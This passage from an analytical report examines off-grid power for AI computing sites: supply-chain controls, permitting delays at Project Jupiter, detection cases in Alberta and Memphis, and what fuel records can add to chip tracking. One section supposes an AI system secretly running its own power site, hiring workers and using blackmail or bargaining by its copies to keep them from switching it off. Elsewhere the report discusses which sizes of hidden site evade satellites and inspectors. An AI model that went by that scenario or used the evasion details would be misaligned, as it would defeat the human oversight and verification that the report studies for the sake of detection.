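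The number of manufacturers is growing too. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier, and most of the newcomers make piston engines. This growth would make it even harder to negotiate an agreement to restrict sales, which would already have been difficult with 12 manufacturers.

Restrictions would still have some effect on a 100 MW site. It needs two dozen large engines plus spares, and the few companies that make such engines usually know where each one goes because they also service it. A 10 MW site could use ordinary 1 MW generators, which dealers in most countries sell as backup for hospitals and factories. The reference site could run on a couple of rented diesel generators at 480 volts, without any of the scarce high-voltage equipment.

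Solar panels are even harder to control. China makes more than 80 percent of them, so its government could cut off a whole country, but it could hardly single out one buyer among millions. According to Ember, Pakistan alone imported about 17,000 MW of panels in 2024. The reference site would need 1/2,800 of that, and even a 100 MW site would need less than 4 percent.

Sanctions have not always kept governments from getting large machines. In 2017, Russia moved four Siemens gas turbines to Crimea, where European sanctions forbade their use, and the two power plants that used them were fully running in 2019. Maintenance is easier to obstruct than delivery because it needs factory parts and specialists, but a short training run would be over before the first overhaul.

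### What a lawful buyer faces at Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a $165 billion data center campus in southern New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (Pitcock, March 2026) set out Oracle's plan to power it with gas, independently of the local grid. By November the site had finished buildings but no electricity.

Part of the delay comes from the air permit. American regulators review a plant like this much more strictly if it could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the developers applied in November 2025 for two separate plants, each just under the limit. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides at full output, so the developers asked for a legal cap of 248.9 tons. The state judged that it couldn't enforce a cap so close to the limit. The developers lowered it to 245 tons,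 but after more than 7,000 public comments they withdrew both applications in April 2026.

They then switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without a flame and would emit about 37 tons. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reports that the state's supreme court suspended the new application in August and let it proceed in September. In October, Oracle announced another redesign. In November, the developers and the state asked to cancel a December hearing because regulators needed more time (KRWG, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026). The state's next governor has promised to pause large data center projects on her first day in office. Opponents also question the supply of scandium, a metal that the fuel cells' manufacturer has to get from China.

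The gas line is also late. It is 17 miles long and costs $60 million, a small fraction of the cost of the campus, according to P&GJ's *New Mexico Blocks Pipeline Segment for Project Jupiter Data Center*. The state's land commissioner refused to let it cross public land, blocking a stretch that New Project Media's *RISK* puts at 0.63 miles. After she refused a second time, the pipeline company postponed the opening from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and a full supply in mid-2028. In KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (2026), the state's attorney general argues that the project "cannot function without the pipeline".

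Much smaller projects can also wait a long time. Olenox (2026), a Texas energy company, announced in November that it had a permit to operate an existing 95-mile pipeline after more than a year of paperwork. It wants to use the gas for a 4 MW power site but has not yet secured a supply.

A hidden site would not apply for permits, and a government could order its own officials to grant them. So the delays at Jupiter mostly show how long opponents can delay a very large project that operates in the open, and they are little evidence about a 1 MW site with a diesel tank. But the pipeline would be a problem for any site of Jupiter's size. Landowners would notice anyone laying 17 miles of gas pipe, and a single landowner was able to stop Jupiter's.

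### The people an operator depends on

Every off-grid site depends on people who could cut its power by refusing to return to work. A 1 MW diesel site might rely on about ten: a fuel merchant, three drivers, three mechanics and a few guards. If each had a 5 percent chance of quitting in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 40 percent. Drivers are easy to replace, but a mechanic may be the only one in the district who knows the engine. A 100 MW site relies on many more people but can more easily manage without any one of them.

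A criminal group may already have some of these people. Mexican cartels steal and smuggle far more fuel than 79 tankers a year, but technical skill is harder for them to find. In the late 2000s, the Zetas cartel ran its own radio network across several Mexican states, with solar panels at some remote antennas, and Mexican journalists linked it to the kidnapping of communications engineers. A kidnapped engineer might keep a radio working, but he would have good reason to sabotage a power plant, and the group might not understand what he had done.

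An AI system would depend on people even more than a gang does. It could order fuel online, hire a mechanic through an agency and monitor the fuel level through a sensor. It could also use several suppliers so that no single one could extort it. But if a driver took the money and didn't come, somebody else would have to fetch the diesel. A gang leader can do that himself or send a relative, while the AI system would have to hire another stranger. If the site held a week of fuel, it would have a week to do so.

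The AI would also be in a weak position in a dispute with its workers. It couldn't take a thief to court without revealing what it was, and it would need other people to carry out any threat against him. The workers would have access to hardware worth tens of millions of dollars and to a switch that turns the AI off. Copies of the system on other computers could try to bargain with them, and blackmail might keep some of them compliant for a while. Solar power would reduce the number of visits, but people would still have to build the plant and replace what breaks. No such site is known to exist, so this reasoning is based on the physical needs of a power plant.

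### Would local protectors keep it running?

People who could cut the power may prefer to be paid to leave it on. The economist Mancur Olson compared a roving bandit, who steals everything and leaves, with a stationary one, who takes a share every year and so has a reason to protect the people he taxes.

A simple formula shows when an armed group would choose to protect a site instead of looting it. If the site pays a fee F each year, the group discounts the future at a rate r, and there is a chance p each year that it loses control of the area, the protection business is worth roughly:

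V = F / (r + p)

Suppose the group could sell the stolen chips for $10 million. With r at 10 percent and p at 30 percent, it would leave the site alone only if the fee were above $4 million a year, which is close to the reference site's diesel power bill. In a calmer area, where p is 5 percent, $1.5 million a year would be enough. These figures are invented, but they suggest that protection costs most where the state is weakest.

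In many wars, armed groups have profited from protecting supply traffic. A 2010 investigation by the US House of Representatives found that Afghan trucking companies, working under a $2.16 billion American contract, paid warlords for safe passage, and that some of the money probably reached the Taliban. In Mali, the government and the jihadists both effectively tax the same fuel trucks, according to an assessment that Sissoko cites. Africa Corps, whose work there consists largely of escorting those trucks, receives mining concessions and gold-refining deals in return. If a computing site's deliveries brought in similar payments, several armed groups might want the site to stay open, including some that were fighting each other.

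This makes small sites harder to shut down than their fuel needs suggest. A local commander who stopped the tankers at a government's request would lose income. But he could also raise his fee once the chips had arrived, since moving them would be slow and dangerous, and he could sell the site to a higher bidder, which might be the government that wanted it closed.

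## Does leaving the grid hide a computing site?

A government has to find a hidden site before it can stop the site's fuel tankers or send inspectors. Leaving the grid keeps a site out of the utility's records, but the site then needs its own power plant, which neighbors, suppliers and satellite analysts may notice.

### The argument that it does

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that an operator of any size could fairly easily evade a search of utility records by generating its own power. They add that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own power, such as the Trump administration's 2026 plan, may make off-grid power look normal. If dozens of companies run private power plants beside their computers, another such plant would not be a reason for suspicion.

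Leaving the grid deprives inspectors of a useful clue mainly for sites of 10 MW or more, because utility records reveal little about small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also have large, steady loads, as do 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Inspectors could work through a list of that length. But a steady 1 MW customer could be a hospital, a hotel or a refrigerated warehouse, and a 0.1 MW site would blend in with millions of American businesses.

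A few governments could use naval reactors instead of engines and solar panels. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India all have nuclear-powered submarines. The reactor in a modern American submarine delivers roughly 30 MW to the propeller and runs for about 30 years without refueling. Russia already supplies power to an Arctic town from a floating plant with two reactors similar to those in its icebreakers. A navy with this experience could presumably power a 10 to 30 MW computing site without fuel deliveries, but it would need a trained crew and a way to get rid of a lot of heat.

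### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. From above, the clearest sign of a data center is its cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as the site gets smaller.

| Site | Typical cooling equipment | American commercial buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of those above 18,500 m² have cooling towers, but only 3% of smaller ones |
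| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3%, including many of the largest |
| 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% |

A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are unusual on a building that small. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter container.

The 10 MW limit rests on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on this one analysis. They also say that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open research describes.

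These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an undiscovered site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They call the whole range very uncertain.

### The traces a power plant leaves

Koopmanschap and Barten base their size limits on the data center's buildings and cooling. An off-grid site also has a power plant, which gives inspectors more to look for. A diesel engine burns about 2.7 MW of fuel to make 1 MW of electricity, and all of that energy ends up as heat, either at the engine or at the computers. The site therefore gives off almost three times as much heat as a grid-powered site with the same hardware.

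The table gives our rough estimates of the size at which each trace would become conspicuous.

| Trace | Diesel | Gas | Solar and batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel purchases | 1 MW in a farming area, 10 MW in a city full of generators | Any size, because the well owner or pipeline company knows where the gas goes | None, unless there is a backup generator |
| Truck traffic | 10 MW | 1 MW for trucked gas, none for piped gas | Only during construction |
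| Engine noise | 1 MW near homes | 1 MW near homes | None, though cooling fans can be loud |
| Exhaust and heat | 10 MW | 10 MW, or less if a known flare goes dim | Only heat from the computers and batteries |
| Equipment orders | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Land | Fuel tanks at 100 MW | Little, apart from any new pipeline | Visible at 1 MW, hard to explain at 10 MW |

Equipment orders reveal little below 100 MW because dealers sell so many ordinary generators and panels.

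A site that runs on flare gas also makes the flare smaller, which the satellites that measure flares might pick up. A dimmer flare proves little by itself, since wells decline and pipelines open. It would mean more alongside the producer's own records, because the volumes should balance:

Gas produced = gas sold + gas flared + gas put back underground + gas used on site

If 220,000 cubic feet of gas a day were missing from this balance, or were listed as fuel at a well with little equipment, an inspector would have good reason to visit.

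Solar panels are visible in ordinary satellite images even at 1 MW, since the array covers several hectares. Researchers have mapped tens of thousands of solar plants this way. Deciding which ones are suspicious is harder. Most large arrays have a power line leading to the grid, so an inspector could concentrate on those without one. Irrigation pumps or a mine could explain 6 MW of panels with no grid line, but few businesses other than a mine could explain 60 MW.

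Engines also shake the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss sensors that pick up vibration, sound and electromagnetic signals. The sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. They are most useful for underground sites, which satellites can't see into.

### How Alberta found its unapproved power plants

Several off-grid computing sites in Alberta have run without the authorities' knowledge. The authorities learned of Link Global's gas-powered bitcoin site north of Edmonton when neighbors complained about the noise. It was one of three sites that the company ran in the province without approval. Link Global never filed an application, which is how earlier cases of this kind had reached the regulator (Bankes, 2021).

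The table covers Link Global's three sites and two that other companies ran. Its main sources are three Alberta Utilities Commission rulings: *Allegations against Link Global Technologies Inc. Phase 1* (2022), which reproduces the original decision of August 2021; *Allegations against Green Block Mining Corp. (formerly Link Global Technologies Inc.)* (2022); and *Settlement Agreement with Avex Energy Inc* (2024). The details of the Brazeau site come from CTV News' *Alberta Utilities Commission fines another unlicenced power generator mining bitcoin*.

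| Site and owner | Capacity | Time in operation | How it came to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon, Link Global | 5 MW | 12 months, the last five mostly by day only | Noise complaints |
| Kirkwall, Link Global | 3.5 MW | 14 months | Added to the Sturgeon case during settlement talks |
| Westlock, Link Global | 8.85 MW | Almost 9 months | A second investigation of the company |
| Red Willow, Avex Energy | 3.55 MW | 8 months | Noise complaints |
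| Brazeau County, Energy Sustain | Almost 1.5 MW | About 3 months | Noise complaints |

Noise exposed all three sites that first drew attention to their owners. At Sturgeon, the sound was at most 1.7 decibels over the night limit, a difference people can barely hear, so neighbors may complain about a plant that only just breaks the rules. In Brazeau County, complaints began the day the plant started, even though the companies had already consulted residents. An investigator measured too much noise but couldn't tell whether it came from the generator or the bitcoin machines.

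Noise doesn't reliably reveal a site, though. Residents almost three kilometers from Red Willow complained, according to CTV News' *Alberta power generator fined for operating without regulatory approval*. Kirkwall had nearly the same capacity and a home about two kilometers away, but nobody complained in 14 months. The commission might never have heard of Kirkwall without the case against Sturgeon.

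Westlock was the largest of the five and opened on March 10, 2021, two days before enforcement staff filed their case over Sturgeon. Staff didn't start investigating Westlock until about September, three weeks after the commission ordered the other two sites to close, according to Rocky Mountain Outlook's *BC company fined 400k for unregulated Sturgeon County power plant*. So a regulator already pursuing the owner apparently took six months to learn about a plant of almost 9 MW. Staff accused the company of concealing its actions. They later dropped concealment as a separate charge, but reserved the right to raise it when the commission set the penalty.

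Many people knew about these sites. At Sturgeon, one company supplied the gas, Link Global ran the generators, and another company initially owned the computers. The wells' surplus gas went into a fourth company's pipeline. Avex had discussed its plans with the commission in 2019 and believed it needed no further approval. Finding the plants mainly required someone to compare what the gas suppliers knew with the list of approved power plants, rather than new sensors.

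Under an AI agreement, even a fairly prompt complaint might come too late to prevent a small training run. If Sturgeon's 5 MW had powered AI chips, they could have reached 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed training limit, in six to nine days. In the seven months before the plant began shutting down at night, they could have done 20 to 40 times that many. The commission heard about the Brazeau plant sooner, three weeks after it started, but 1.5 MW of AI chips could reach the same limit in 19 to 29 days.

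### Counting turbines at Memphis

The location of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, was public, but the size of its power plant was in dispute. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* included a photograph of the turbines and the street address from which people could see them.

In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the turbines, released aerial photographs showing 35 of them, almost twice the number previously known. The mayor of Memphis replied that, according to xAI, only 15 were running. The group then sent up a photographer with a thermal camera. Its *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. The timeline in its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* puts the two sets of images 15 days apart.

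The equipment was simple. *Inside the reporting*, from Floodlight, a news organization that covers energy, describes a handheld thermal camera used in an airplane. Floodlight later used a drone to film the power plant for Colossus 2 in Mississippi. Its article *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that the footage, from late January 2026, showed turbines running without the required permit.

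The Law Center was a party to the dispute, but anybody can count the turbines in its photographs. The thermal images are good evidence that most of the turbines were running that day. They don't show how much electricity each was producing, because a turbine at half power is still hot. Inspectors can therefore use a count to work out the plant's maximum output, but they have to estimate its actual output.

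Both flights were also over a country that allowed them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a government can refuse inspection aircraft entry to its airspace, which makes aerial searches weakest against the states most able to build a large hidden site. Satellites don't need permission. The NAACP, an American civil rights organization, later cited satellite images of the Memphis site to show that xAI had removed some of its turbines.

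Memphis is good evidence that outsiders can check an owner's claims about a large gas plant, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could have found the plant without being told where it was.

### The sites that nobody has found

We know of all these cases because somebody discovered them or their owners made no secret of them. A quiet site in an empty area would not be on the list, so we can't use the list to estimate what share of off-grid sites go unnoticed. Five known cases would mean about ten sites in total if regulators find half of them, but about a hundred if they find one in twenty.

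Link Global's three sites give a slight hint of how often noise complaints expose a site, since investigators eventually learned about all three, including one that had drawn no complaints. Noise complaints are known to have exposed only one. But one in three is probably too high an estimate, because Link Global came to notice through having at least one noisy site, and companies with only quiet sites would be missing from the count.

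In Alberta, a generator below 1 MW that supplies a single user doesn't need approval from the utilities commission, CTV News reported in 2024. A 0.1 MW computing site could therefore operate legally without the commission knowing about it.

These cases could also make detection look easier or harder than it would be under an AI agreement. The companies were careless or mistaken about the rules, and most were not trying hard to hide. A government breaking an agreement would take more care. But nobody in Alberta was searching for secret computing sites. The commission mostly waited for someone to call, and inspectors with access to gas, fuel and equipment records might have found the same plants much sooner.

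### What could fuel records add to chip tracking?

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies can make the chips, so inspectors can start counting at the factory. Data centers are harder to find, especially if an operator splits the hardware among many small buildings. They would still monitor data centers as a backup, and fuel and generator records could help.

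Hidden off-grid sites would matter most for chips that exist before an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million. Most of those are probably in smaller companies' ordinary data centers, but a million chips could also fill a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 each. If the agreement then tracks every new chip, inspectors only have to find these older chips once.

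Fuel records alone would produce too many suspects among small sites. As an invented example, suppose a country has 10,000 off-grid power users of around 1 MW, of which five are hidden AI sites. A search of fuel records picks out 80 percent of the AI sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Inspectors get a list of about 504 places, only four of which are AI sites. If the country also has 200 users of around 10 MW, one of them a hidden AI site, the same search gives a list of about 11 places, with an 80 percent chance that the AI site is among them. Inspectors could visit all 11 in a few weeks. For the 1 MW sites, they would first need another clue, such as a missing shipment of chips.

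Once inspectors are at a site, its power plant can help them check the owner's claims. An engine's control panel usually counts its running hours. A backup generator might run for less than 100 hours a year, while one that supplies a constant load without a spare runs for nearly all 8,760. If an owner declares 1,000 H100-equivalents, which need at most 1.5 MW, but buys enough fuel for 3 MW, the site may have undeclared chips. Some proposed agreements would also require owners to switch off hardware that inspectors can't otherwise verify, and inspectors could use a fuel meter to check independently that it stayed off.

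All of this depends on a government that keeps honest records and lets inspectors see them. A hostile government could take fuel from army depots, report false sales and keep aircraft away. Its documents might look normal and mislead inspectors who trusted them. Inspectors would then have to rely on satellites and on people willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well, and a power plant adds drivers and mechanics as possible witnesses. But witnesses would need a safe way to reach somebody outside the country.

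Where there is hardly any government, the records may not exist. Traders sell smuggled diesel for cash, nobody licenses generators, and an armed group may control the road. The neighbors in Sturgeon County could call a commission with the power to inspect and close the plant, but people in a militia-held district have no such regulator and may not find one more loud generator unusual.

Chip tracking has an advantage in both places because much of it happens abroad. Unless a country makes its own AI chips, its government can't rewrite the production records of the foreign factories that supply it. Smugglers could still divert chips in transit, but inspectors would at least know how many were missing.
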